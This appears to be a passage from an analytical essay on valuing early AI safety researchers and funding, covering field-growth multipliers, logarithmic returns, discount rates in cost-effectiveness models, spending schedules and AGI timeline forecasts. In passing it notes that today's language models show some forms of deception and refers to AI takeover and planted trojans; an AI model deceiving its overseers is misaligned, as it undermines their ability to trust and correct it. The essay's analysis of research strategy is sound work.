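Departures lower the growth rate. If each member brings in 0.3 people a year and a tenth of members leave annually, *r* is 0.2. In a logistic model the plateau also falls, from 2,000 to 1,333 in the worked example, because the field has to keep replacing the people it loses.

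With departures, the early member still adds 133 researcher-years in the long run. The field ends up smaller, but because it grows more slowly, one extra person brings its growth forward by more days, and the two effects cancel. The work takes longer to arrive, however. After ten years the early member has added 26 researcher-years instead of 43, so departures matter most when time is short.

Tomasik thinks people underestimate this risk in themselves. He cites research by psychologists at Harvard and elsewhere in which people of all ages could see how much they had changed over the past decade but expected to change much less over the next one. He advises people to discount their own future years by the chance that they will have lost interest.

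Tomasik considers even the logistic curve too optimistic, since most past social movements no longer exist and some, like Occupy Wall Street, held public attention only briefly. If a movement takes the same time to rise and fade whenever it starts, starting it a year earlier mostly makes it end a year earlier. The total amount of work barely changes, although more of it gets done before any given date.

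### The deadline

AI safety may have a fixed date of this kind. Tomasik makes an exception to his critique for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. If AGI's arrival locks in the values that shape the future, a movement's influence counts only until then. Starting a year earlier would help a movement a good deal if it is still growing steeply when AGI arrives, but little if it has levelled off.

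In the worked example, the field reaches about a third of its final size after ten years. If the deadline comes then, the early member has added 43 researcher-years, two thirds of the 64 that pure exponential growth would give. If the deadline comes after twenty years, the field is near its final size, and the early member has added less than a tenth of what exponential growth would give.

Forecasts of the real deadline differ by decades. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

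Their forecast changed a lot in under three months. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was a November report by the evaluator METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and that AI had probably caused most of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) draws on the same report and puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028.

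Others expect a longer wait. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, his interview with Wiblin, Ord says transformative AI is probably about a decade away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median expert forecast of 2050 for the date by which most of its panel will agree that AGI exists. That is a demanding test, and the panel answered before METR published its report. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical prediction, underestimated it most, while experts did better but still underestimated it. This record supports the earlier dates, though a forecast that can move this far in three months could also move back.

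If the deadline came in 2027 or 2028, the plateau would not have reduced the multiplier of people who joined in 2012, because the field would still be growing quickly. If members caused all the growth and *r* was 0.24 throughout, the first year of work in 2012 has a multiplier of about 41 by the end of 2027. If they caused half the growth, the multiplier is about 6.

Someone who joins in December 2026 has far less time to grow the field by recruiting others. Wage thought it would take most people up to two years to recruit an equal. At two years per round, a person who joined in 2012 had time for eight rounds in a row by the end of 2027, while the newcomer has about 13 months, which is too short for one.

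A longer deadline gives the newcomer's work much time to compound only if the field still has room to grow. With a plateau of 5,000 people and ten years left, the newcomer adds about 12 researcher-years, 10 of them the newcomer's own. With a plateau of 20,000, the total is about 28. With two years left, the total is between 2 and 3 for either plateau. Someone unsure about the deadline should therefore expect most of the compounding to come from the scenarios with more time, even if those are less likely.

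These figures assume that newcomers can do useful work from the first day, which was disputed in March 2026 in the comments on the article on capacity-building. One commenter thought half of new entrants might never catch up with AI systems, expected AI to outdo top experts around 2028, and was ready to put less effort into attracting beginners. Bergal replied that new people are often useful within a year, and conceded only that short timelines count somewhat against programmes for high-school students.

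Another participant thought the premise was wrong, because most of the field's effect comes from helping people understand AI and its risks, and very little from research. The first commenter conceded that the argument was much weaker for policy and communications, but said that newcomers who can't contribute to research still have trouble finding mentors. The commenter also said that someone with little background in AI safety may soon add nothing to a team of AI agents that another AI could manage.

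The forecasts have since become less favorable for new researchers. A recruit who starts in December 2026 and needs most of a year to become useful would be ready in late 2027, when Lifland and colleagues expect AI systems to be replacing human researchers. Jurkovic thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety have plans that are unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months, and urges them to press AI companies and the California government for a slowdown or a pause. Recruits can help with that almost immediately, and a slowdown or pause would give the researchers among them more time to become useful.

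## Diminishing returns and feedback from past work

The first ten people to work on a problem usually contribute more than ten people who join a thousand others. So 40 extra researcher-years, a gain that compounding can produce, are worth less in a large field than in a small one. Around 2015, Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, calculated the size of this difference while studying whether safety researchers should prepare for AI that comes soon or decades later.

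### Problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt observes that people can estimate what it would cost to give every child a laptop, but have little idea how hard it is to build an economical fusion reactor or write down a concrete description of human values. He treats each problem of the second kind as having an unknown difficulty, *D*. Spending *D* resources solves it completely, and spending less achieves nothing.

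Someone who can't guess *D* to within a factor of ten should spread their belief widely. He suggests a rule of thumb: no tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000, should seem more than 30 percent likely to contain *D*. The simplest belief that fits is flat on a logarithmic scale. It runs from *x*, the least work that could plausibly be enough, to *y*, the most the problem could plausibly take. The chance of success after *z* units of work is then the share of that range already covered:

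chance of success = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

Suppose making AI safe could take anywhere from 100 to a million researcher-years, and the amount needed is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold intervals in that range. Within the range, each tenfold increase in work then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years helps as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000, but takes a hundredth of the additional work.

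The value of one more unit of work is the slope of this curve:

gain from one more unit = 1 / (*z* × ln(*y*/*x*))

The logarithm is fixed at about 9.2 in the example, so the gain depends only on *z*. One more researcher-year adds 0.011 percentage points if the field does 1,000 in total, and a tenth of that if it does 10,000. The total counts all the work people will have done by the time they need the answer, including work that nobody has started yet. An extra year in 2012 and an equally good one in 2026 both add one to the same total, so they are worth the same unless the early one changes what other people do.

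Nobody's beliefs are exactly flat, but Cotton-Barratt estimates that the approximation in his example is never off by much more than a factor of 2 over the central range. Total ignorance about the scale of the problem also gives a gain proportional to 1/*z*. A group that would recognise a solution, and has not found one after 1,000 researcher-years, can rule out the easy end of the range, which raises the gain slightly, from 0.011 to 0.014 points. This increase may not apply to safety researchers, because they may be unable to tell whether a method works on very capable AI until such AI exists.

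In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that returns should also be roughly logarithmic for a whole research field, provided that its problems vary smoothly in difficulty over several factors of ten, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If researchers take the easiest problems first, each tenfold step in difficulty contains about as many problems as the last, and so yields about as much benefit, but takes ten times the resources.

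The logarithmic rule can hold approximately even when researchers allocate their effort poorly. Cotton-Barratt modeled a field of 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before, whose researchers knew nothing about the problems' difficulty and split their effort evenly. As total work rose from 1,000 units to 2,000, the value of an extra unit fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with the factor of 2 that logarithmic returns predict. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He warns that the approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field, so it may be unreliable for valuing people who joined AI safety when it had a few dozen members or fewer.

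### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, uses this rule to compare safety work for a world in which roughly human-level general AI arrives by 2035 with safety work for a world in which it arrives in the five or so decades after that. He built two models that deliberately err in opposite directions.

His direct-value model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. An extra unit of work is then worth the probability of the scenario times the relevance of today's work to it, divided by all the work the scenario will receive before the deadline. If AI arrives later, other people have more time to work on the problem, so each unit of work aimed at that scenario adds less.

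Cotton-Barratt's growth model assumes that a field grows in proportion to the work already done in it. If the field has done 50 researcher-years of work, one more makes its total 2 percent higher at every later date. Under logarithmic returns, a 2 percent increase is worth the same whether the final total is 1,000 or 10,000 researcher-years. An extra unit of work is therefore worth 1/(work done so far), whatever the deadline. Cotton-Barratt thought the assumptions were probably unrealistic, because they require strong feedback and growth that never levels off. He also noted that they favour work on later AI.

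Researchers at the institute supplied the inputs.

| Input | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI soon ÷ chance of AI later | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work to AI soon ÷ relevance to AI later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline if AI comes later ÷ total if it comes soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done for AI later ÷ work already done for AI soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

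The direct-value model multiplies the first three medians, 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, and gives 3.3. In this model, extra work on AI arriving soon was worth about three times as much as extra work on AI arriving later, even though the researchers thought early arrival much less likely. The growth model multiplies 0.22 by 3 and gives 0.66, so extra work on later AI was worth about 1.5 times as much as extra work on early AI.

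The data are thin. Eight people estimated the odds after a discussion, and five answered each of the other questions without one. With the median odds and either all the lowest or all the highest answers to the other questions, the direct-value model gives results from 0.15 to 20, and the growth model from 0.22 to 2.2. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the models. He concluded from them that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that work on later AI was useful mainly for attracting attention and more work. More tentatively, he thought the field should shift towards work on AI arriving soon.

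He suspected that people avoided that scenario partly for fear of looking silly. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will very likely look wasted afterwards.

The odds have since changed. On Ord's median date of 2038, arrival before 2035 is about as likely as arrival in the following 50 years. Replacing 0.22 with 1 and keeping the other medians raises the two results to 15 and 3. The other inputs have probably changed too. Much of the field's recent work has been on systems like today's, which counts as past work on AI arriving soon and brings the growth model's figure back down.

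Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes a current version of this comparison, considering full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For reducing the risk of an AI takeover, it recommends that experienced people who can immediately do direct work plan for the earlier dates, when fewer others will have had time to help. It recommends that funders plan for dates nearer to 2035, because it takes time to use money to train researchers and build new organizations.

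The note also includes a factor that Cotton-Barratt's models leave out, the value of the future if people avoid a takeover. Its two sets of estimates put that value 30 to 50 percent higher for 2035 than for 2027, mostly because a very sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The note acknowledges that estimates made on a different day could have changed the order.

### The multiplier in the two models

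Each model gives a value for one extra researcher-year on the same problem. The direct-value model makes it proportional to 1/(total work by the deadline), and the growth model makes it proportional to 1/(work done so far). Dividing the growth value by the direct value gives

(total work by the deadline) / (work done so far)

This ratio is the field-growth multiplier. A field that has done 50 researcher-years and will have done 1,000 by the deadline has a multiplier of 20. Without feedback, one extra researcher-year today raises the final total by one, which in the earlier example adds 0.011 percentage points to the chance of success. With full feedback, it raises the final total by 20, which adds about 0.22 percentage points.

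Most of the fivefold gap between 3.3 and 0.66 comes from the difference in field-growth multipliers. The medians for total work and past work imply that the multiplier is 10/3, or about 3.3, times as large for later AI as for AI arriving soon, because the field would have longer to grow. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from the relevance of today's work, which the growth model does not include.

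A larger multiplier does not always mean more value. If the same field does 10,000 researcher-years of work by the deadline, the growth model's multiplier rises from 20 to 200, but each researcher-year is worth a tenth as much, so the gain is still 0.22 percentage points. If full feedback and logarithmic returns both hold, an early researcher's value depends on the field's size when they joined, not its eventual size.

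### Between no feedback and full feedback

Cotton-Barratt did not model the middle ground. The step that follows is an extension of his models and does not appear in his report.

Let *W* be the total number of researcher-years the field has done so far. The speed at which *W* grows is the number of people currently working. Suppose that number depends partly on past work:

d*W*/d*t* = *k*(*t*) × *W*^*e*

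Here *k*(*t*) stands for everything outside the field that affects its size, such as news coverage, the success of chatbots or a donor's change of mind. The feedback exponent, *e*, measures how strongly the field's size depends on past work. If past work were 1 percent greater, about *e* percent more people would be working in the field now. The field's size doesn't depend on past work when *e* = 0, as in the direct-value model, and is proportional to it when *e* = 1, as in the growth model.

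Now add one researcher-year and compare the field with and without it. The gap between the two totals grows at *e* times the percentage rate at which *W* itself grows, since differentiating *W*^*e* brings down a factor of *e*. If *W* grows by 10 percent in a year and *e* is 0.5, the gap grows by about 5 percent. Adding this up until the deadline gives

*M* = (*W* at the deadline / *W* now)^*e*

| Feedback exponent | *W* grows 5-fold | *W* grows 20-fold | *W* grows 100-fold |
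|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 3.3 | 9.5 | 32 |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 |

The multiplier falls quickly as *e* drops below 1. If *W* grows 20-fold and past work has half the influence that the growth model assumes, an early researcher-year is worth 4.5 researcher-years, not 10.

The outside influences, *k*(*t*), affect the result only through the final size of *W*. When *e* is 0.5, a chatbot boom that quadruples the final *W* doubles the early members' multiplier, even though they did nothing to cause the boom, because it brings in more people when earlier work has prepared the field for them. Acelas describes something similar in 2022, when public interest surged and a community was ready to train newcomers. If as many newcomers would have come and found their way as easily without that community, *e* is 0 and the early members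 get no credit for them.

For a field that grows at a steady rate, *e* is the share of the growth rate that comes from past work, and the rest comes from outside. At a growth rate of 0.24, *W* grows 11-fold in ten years. With *e* = 1 the multiplier is 11, or 9.8 if the extra work is spread over the first year. With *e* = 0.5 it is 3.3, the same as the earlier exponential formula gives with the growth rate cut in half.

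The exponent also gives a precise meaning to Cotton-Barratt's view that the truth lies between his two models. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra researcher-year at *e* = 0.5 is the geometric mean of its values in the two models. The geometric mean of his published results, 3.3 and 0.66, is about 1.5, so work on AI arriving soon is still modestly better. The two kinds of work are equally valuable when *e* is about 0.74.

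Any growth curve is consistent with any value of *e* if we assume suitable outside influences, so only evidence on how much of the growth early members caused can narrow down *e*.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a similar exponent in a model for funders. Research progress per year equals spending raised to one power times the existing stock of research raised to another. The second power is positive if past research makes new research easier, for instance by attracting talented people or splitting the problem into parts that many can work on at once. It is negative if newcomers have ever more to read, or if progress comes to depend on a few hard questions. Cook set it at 0, with a 90 percent interval from −1.5 to 1. He reports spending at least five minutes on each such estimate, and sometimes only five.

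Their exponent is not quite *e*, because it describes how productive new spending is, not how many people join. For research by outsiders, they suggest a closer match, with growth proportional to the existing stock raised to a power between 0 and 1. They say their poor treatment of outside research is probably the model's biggest weakness.

### If returns are not logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt wrote in the appendix to his report that the assumption of logarithmic returns "was doing quite a bit of work". The assumption affects the multiplier's value but not its formula.

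Returns could diminish more slowly. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, a post on the EA Forum, Coefficient Giving treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it modelled GiveWell's with an exponent of 0.375. With that exponent, doubling total spending makes an extra dollar worth 23 percent less, compared with 50 percent less under logarithmic returns. GiveWell's charities work mostly in global health, so the figure is weak evidence about AI research, but it shows that the choice of curve matters a lot. If AI safety had such returns and full feedback, the value of an early year would depend on the field's final total. An early year would be 4.2 times as valuable if the field grew to 10,000 researcher-years instead of 1,000.

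Returns could also increase at first. Cook and Corlouer assume that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly while preparation is poor, then steeply, then levels off. With their default inputs, raising the starting budget from 1 percent of its actual level to 10 percent adds 5 percentage points to their measure of success. The next tenfold increase adds 23 points, and the one after that adds 35. With logarithmic returns, the three gains would be equal. If the field is still on the lower part of such a curve, people who attract many others are worth more than Cotton-Barratt's growth model implies, because each newcomer makes the next one more useful.

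### What a single exponent leaves out

The formula treats *e* as constant, but *e* probably falls as a field matures. Nearly everyone who joins a field of 20 people has met one of them or read their work, whereas students hear about a field of 1,100 in the news and universities advertise jobs in it. The multiplier for a period in which *e* changes is the product of the multipliers for its parts. Suppose *W* grows 5-fold while *e* is 0.9 and then another 4-fold while *e* is 0.2. Someone who was there at the start has a multiplier of 5.6, and someone who joined when *e* fell has a multiplier of 1.3. A constant *e* of 0.5 would give them 4.5 and 2, underestimating the first multiplier and overestimating the second.

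When the field's size levels off, *e* falls close to zero. In the worked example of logistic growth, the field is near its maximum size after 20 years, but its members keep working, so total work more than doubles over the next ten years, from about 16,000 to about 35,000 researcher-years. The early member's contribution rises only from 121 to 133. Applying *e* = 1 for all 30 years would give more than twice the actual contribution.

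The formula also counts every researcher-year equally. Ord thought it plausible that early research is worth only a tenth as much as later research. If so, and the multiplier is 4.5, an early year is worth about 3.6 later ones, because the discount applies only to the original year. If the multiplier is 1, an early year is worth a tenth of a later one. The quality of early research therefore affects the estimate most if that research attracted few or no other researchers.

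Recruits can vary just as widely in quality. Cook and Corlouer guess that the best fifth of research spending produces about 60 percent of the progress. If researchers differed as much, one recruit from the top fifth would be worth six from the rest, and an early member who brought in two people from the top fifth could have done more than a member who brought in ten from the rest.

Early work can also change what later researchers do without changing how many there are. Cotton-Barratt's models treat work on early and late AI as independent, which he called unrealistic. Commenting on his report's announcement, *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a reader suggested that funding research on AI arriving soon could improve both the quantity and the quality of research on later AI. Another asked what such research would look like. Cotton-Barratt suggested studying the designs most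 likely to lead to AI, working on ways to contain it, and collecting good data on human values, but acknowledged that all of these could turn out to be useless.

An early researcher-year that makes the next 1,000 researcher-years 1 percent more relevant adds the equivalent of ten researcher-years, even if it attracts nobody to the field. If it instead makes them 1 percent less relevant, the field loses ten, more than twice the 4.5 that the same year adds through growth when *W* grows 20-fold and *e* is 0.5.

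## Discount rates in cost-effectiveness models

People who choose between programmes usually apply a research discount rate rather than estimate a feedback exponent. This rate is the percentage by which a model values a researcher-year less for each year it is delayed. If the rate is meant to reflect early researchers attracting later ones, it already includes a field-growth multiplier.

### How the Center for AI Safety counts research

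The clearest example is a set of models that the Center for AI Safety commissioned and published in July 2023, which measure programmes in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of research (50 weeks of 40 hours) done now, at peak productivity, by a research scientist of average ability among machine-learning researchers. The research must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people fooling AI systems with specially designed inputs. A year of research that differs in any of these respects counts for more or less than one QARY.

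*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) gives the calculation for one participant, which covers the 60 years after the programme starts:

QARYs = role × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) d*t*

The programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

The weights vary a lot. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of a scientist. Research on trojans, hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness. Work that the center considers to have little to do with safety has a weight of zero.

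For comparison, the center also valued paying a talented scientist $500,000 to spend a year on trojans instead of something irrelevant. It assumed the scientist was ten times as able as average, and multiplying this by the tenfold weight for the topic gives 100 QARYs. Discounting within the year and a small productivity adjustment reduce this to 84, or about 170 QARYs per $1 million. The result confused one reader, because it counts one person's year of work as 84 years of research.

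The discount rate matters more for students because most of their research lies far in the future. The center's simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates, each with a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist and working from two years after the start until year 60. Without discounting, the programme produces 11.6 QARYs. At a discount rate of 20 percent a year, those 58 years are worth 2.9 years of research today, and the programme produces about 0.6 QARYs.

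### Where the 20 percent comes from

The center's default rate is 20 percent. Its modellers observed that subfields of machine learning often grow exponentially at first. A topic is most neglected in that period, and its few researchers have the most influence over its direction. The modellers thought it reasonable to imagine that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, would have 20 percent more researchers today if it had started a year earlier. They also found 30 percent plausible, particularly if timelines are short, and acknowledged that others disagree.

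This is Wage's argument for haste expressed as a percentage. If research next year is worth 0.8 times as much as research now, research now is worth 1.25 times as much as research next year. A 20 percent discount rate therefore corresponds to a field that grows by 25 percent a year because of its own members. If a year's head start would make the field only 20 percent larger, the rate should be about 17 percent. Over eight years, the 20 percent rate makes early research worth 6 times as much as later research, compared with 4.3 times at the 17 percent rate.

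At AI safety's continuous growth rate of 0.24, the discount rate should be 21 percent if past work causes all of the growth (a feedback exponent of 1) and 11 percent if it causes half. The center's default is therefore about right only under the first assumption, which is generous.

The field's early neglect adds little to the case for the discount rate, because under logarithmic returns an early year of work is worth more than a later one only if it changes what other people do.

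The rate should also fall as a field matures. In the earlier example of a field that starts with 50 people and levels off at 2,000, waiting a year to join reduces the value of joining by 25 percent at the start, 17 percent after ten years and 2 percent after twenty. A fixed 20 percent rate over 60 years makes one researcher-year in 2023 worth about 650,000 researcher-years in 2083, which is the same problem as in Tomasik's example of activists in 1975.

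### Six years or a quarter of a year

A third-year undergraduate needs roughly eight years to finish a PhD. At the center's rate, under which research becomes 20 percent less valuable each year, a year of research today is worth 1/0.8⁸, or about 6, years of research done then. If research instead becomes 20 percent more valuable each year, a year of research today is worth 1/1.2⁸, or about 0.23, years of research done then. The value of the student's future work relative to work done today therefore differs by a factor of about 26 between the two rates.

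The second view is plausible because later researchers will have more advanced AI to study and better concepts for studying it. The center's modellers replied that today's language models already show some forms of deception, which makes them useful small-scale examples, and that work on benchmarks will still apply if the design of AI systems changes. If "later" meant ten years, Ord's guess that research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of later research would imply a gain of at least 26 percent a year.

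But Ord also thought that growing the movement was most valuable early. Someone can consistently believe that direct work gains value with time while recruiting loses it. A single discount rate combines the two effects, so people who disagree about whether it should be positive or negative may be thinking of different kinds of work.

### How the rate reorders programmes

The table gives the center's estimates in QARYs per $1 million, before and after it adjusted for productivity over a career, people leaving AI, and time discounting. The first four programmes are for students and the last three for professionals.

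| Programme | Before adjustments | After adjustments | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high-school students | 340 | 4.7 | 72-fold |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | 1,000 | 19 | 53-fold |
| Group at a top university, including PhD students | 2,800 | 140 | 20-fold |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 18,000 | 340 | 53-fold |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition | 5,500 | 390 | 14-fold |
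| Workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | 47,000 | 3,300 | 14-fold |
| Social event at NeurIPS | 394,000 | 29,000 | 14-fold |

The adjustments reduce the estimated cost-effectiveness of programmes for younger people the most. Stipends are more than three times as cost-effective as the prize competition before the adjustments, but slightly less cost-effective after them. Among the student programmes, the university group does best at very high discount rates, because PhD students will do research soon, and ties for last at very low ones. If later research is worth enough more than current research, stipends are more cost-effective than even the conference social.

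According to the center, switching between two plausible views about which topics matter could change a programme's result a thousandfold, so the discount rate is not the biggest uncertainty in these figures. The center's staff and outside practitioners supplied most of the inputs after "a short moment of thought". The social event comes out so far ahead because it cost only $5,200 and the model assumes that it slightly shifted the research of many people. The benefit would be very unlikely to grow in proportion if the event were repeated a thousand times.

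The discount rate also affects the value of bringing people in sooner. Ryan Kidd of MATS, commenting on Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* in January 2024, wrote that much of the impact of MATS comes from speeding up researchers who might have entered the field anyway. At a 20 percent discount rate, giving someone a year's head start on a 20-year career is worth 20 percent as much as recruiting someone new, up from 5 percent without discounting, because the extra year comes first and is discounted least.

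### Counting the same recruits twice

A model can account for a field's growth either by using a discount rate that reflects it or by counting the later researchers whom an early researcher brings in. A model that does both counts those recruits twice.

Suppose each researcher-year leads to a quarter of a researcher-year in every following year. One extra researcher-year now becomes a total of 9.3 after ten years, so its multiplier is 9.3. The 20 percent discount rate gives the same multiplier because it makes research now worth 1.25¹⁰, or 9.3, times as much as research in ten years.

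Suppose an analyst lists the recruits' work, discounts it at 20 percent and adds it to the original year. The recruits do 0.25 researcher-years in the first year and 0.31 in the second, each worth 0.2 today, and every later year also adds 0.2. After ten years, the original researcher-year appears to be worth three researcher-years done at the same moment, which can't be right. This threefold error grows with each further year the analyst counts.

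The center's models avoid this mistake because they count only participants' own research, not their recruits'. Someone could make it by borrowing the 20 percent rate and also counting the people graduates train. An analyst who wants to count recruits should first take growth out of the discount rate. The remaining rate should reflect only other reasons to prefer early work, such as the chance that AI arrives first, and reasons to prefer later work, such as better models to study.

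Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and forget that a QARY already includes a discount. AI Safety Camp, a volunteer-friendly programme that puts newcomers into research teams, had commissioned the evaluation that Kidd commented on. When a reader asked how the camp compared with the center's programmes, Sam Holton, who led the evaluation, assumed that a new researcher cost $30,000 to produce and would do ten QARYs of work. That gives 333 QARYs per $1 million.

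Joel Becker objected that this was far too optimistic. At a discount rate of 20 percent a year, even an endless career adds up to only five discounted years, so a figure of ten was impossible. The center also counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Holton recalculated with 4.5 discounted years for a ten-year career, assumed that half of the new researchers would become scientists, ignored the rest, and got about 75 QARYs per $1 million. He added that a three-year delay before newcomers start work would roughly halve this.

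The revised figure falls between the center's estimates for its summer course and for the university group. The comparison is rough because Holton did not adjust for ability or for relevance, which matters most in the center's models.

### A model that tracks growth separately

Cook and Corlouer modeled a different decision, how fast a funder should spend money on AI safety. Their 2022 model tracks stocks of money, research and influence. Money earns a return until the funder spends it. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI systems. Influence is how much control the funder has over how companies and governments develop AI. Each year the funder divides its spending between research and influence, and the model searches for the spending schedule that gives the best chance that AI goes well.

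The stocks of money, research and influence each grow or shrink at their own rate. Cook guessed that the movement's money was growing by 20 percent a year and would slow to 8.5 percent. Doubling annual spending on research produces only 23 percent more research, and doubling spending on influence produces only 15 percent more influence. Existing influence makes new influence easier to get, but half of existing influence fades in under three years. Influence also becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it, and a dollar in 2022 bought 60 percent as much as in 2015.

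Because the model tracks growth explicitly, its discount rate can be small. Cook chose 2 percent a year, mainly to cover other catastrophes that could make the work pointless. Money in the model grows by 20 percent a year, which is a reason to wait, but influence builds on itself and gets more expensive, which is a reason to start early.

The table gives the share of its money that the funder should spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030.

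| Difficulty of making AI safe | Even odds of AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending 3 percent or less. Greater difficulty is a reason to spend faster if AGI is close, but a reason to save if it is decades away, because a funder with little money does better to build up enough to reach the steep part of the S-shaped success curve.

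Their estimate of the money available shows how unreliable such inputs are. It included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. Cook then released a version that allowed for uncertainty about nearly every input, including the possibility that the funder's money would shrink. In that version, the best fixed spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8 percent a year until then and 6 percent afterwards. Funders were spending at a lower rate than any of these, so the advice to spend faster was more reliable than any particular percentage.

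Their second model is closer to the argument about early researchers. In it, the community has a stock of capacity made up of people, skills, trust, money and some kinds of knowledge. It can let this capacity grow, by 40 percent a year at first and 20 percent later, or use some of it for direct work that loses half its value in about 17 months. The best plan uses at most about 3 percent of capacity a year for direct work if the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, and 5 to 10 percent if it is 2030.

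The capacity model leaves out the people direct work attracts, so it probably recommends too little direct work. Cook later acknowledged that many kinds of direct work may also build capacity.

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook 2022) compares a median AGI date of 2027 with one of 2039. A funder who had been nearly certain of the later date and then became convinced of the earlier one could raise its expected success by about 40 percent by changing its plan. The gain was about 20 percent for a change of mind in the other direction. Shifts in confidence of less than ten percentage points made almost no difference. The gains were larger in the model of community capacity than in the model of money, partly because capacity grows faster, so using it early gives up more growth.

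### Soares's trade

Seven years before these models, Nate Soares, who led MIRI, wrote during its fundraiser that he would "very likely take $10M today over $20M in five years". Tomasik calculated that this implies a discount rate of about 15 percent a year. The center defines the rate as the value lost by waiting a year, which makes it 13 percent. Both figures are minimums, because Soares preferred the $10 million to the later $20 million. If the center's 20 percent rate applied to money, $10 million today would be equivalent to about $30 million received in five years.

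Soares, who was asking for donations at the time, expected large funders to enter the field within five years and ease MIRI's shortage of money. He also thought that early growth would let MIRI steer AI researchers' new interest in safety towards long-term risks, and that starting to expand in 2018 instead of 2015 might miss the chance. This second reason is a field-growth argument about influence on later researchers.

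Tomasik thought the expected funding was a weak reason for haste by itself. If $20 million is coming anyway, $1 million given now brings the total to $21 million. He found it more convincing that early money might attract later money or give MIRI more influence over how others spent theirs. He did not think donors should use the rate for charity in general. Subtracting a 5 percent return on investments leaves about 10 percent a year, which would make a dollar given in 2000 worth 17 times as much as one given in 2030. He doubted that the value of giving falls that fast overall, because new causes become promising as old ones get funded.

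Soares was right about the money. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made its first grant on AI risk in August 2015 and had given $243.5 million by October 2022. It is harder to judge what early growth at MIRI would have achieved, because the institute's main focus shifted in about 2022 from technical research to warning people about the race to superintelligence, according to MIRI (2025). In 2025 it ran its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. An extra $10 million in 2015 might have funded more of the research that MIRI later moved away from, although the researchers it attracted could have been useful elsewhere.

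### What funders use in 2025 and 2026

The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, now makes much the same argument as Soares but doesn't state a rate. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that work writes that resources today are worth more than resources in two years, because organizations need time to hire, expand and plan. Coefficient Giving also expects a wave of new donors and wants the field to be large enough to use their money well. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026.

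Coefficient Giving's attitude to delay seems to have changed within the year. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published in March, warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because it would put longer-term growth first if the two conflicted. The main AI example in the letter's section "Early bets compound" is MATS, which received a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project run by students. Chief executive Alexander Berger discloses that his wife now works at MATS. Because MATS was chosen as an example for its success, it can't show the average return on early grants.

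Coefficient Giving has historically tried to equalize marginal returns, so that an extra dollar does about as much good in one area as in another. Its staff reject useful grants that fall below a minimum return. That minimum implies a discount rate, because a funder that turns down a good grant expects to find a better use for the money later. The more value the funder expects to lose by waiting a year, the lower its minimum should be now.

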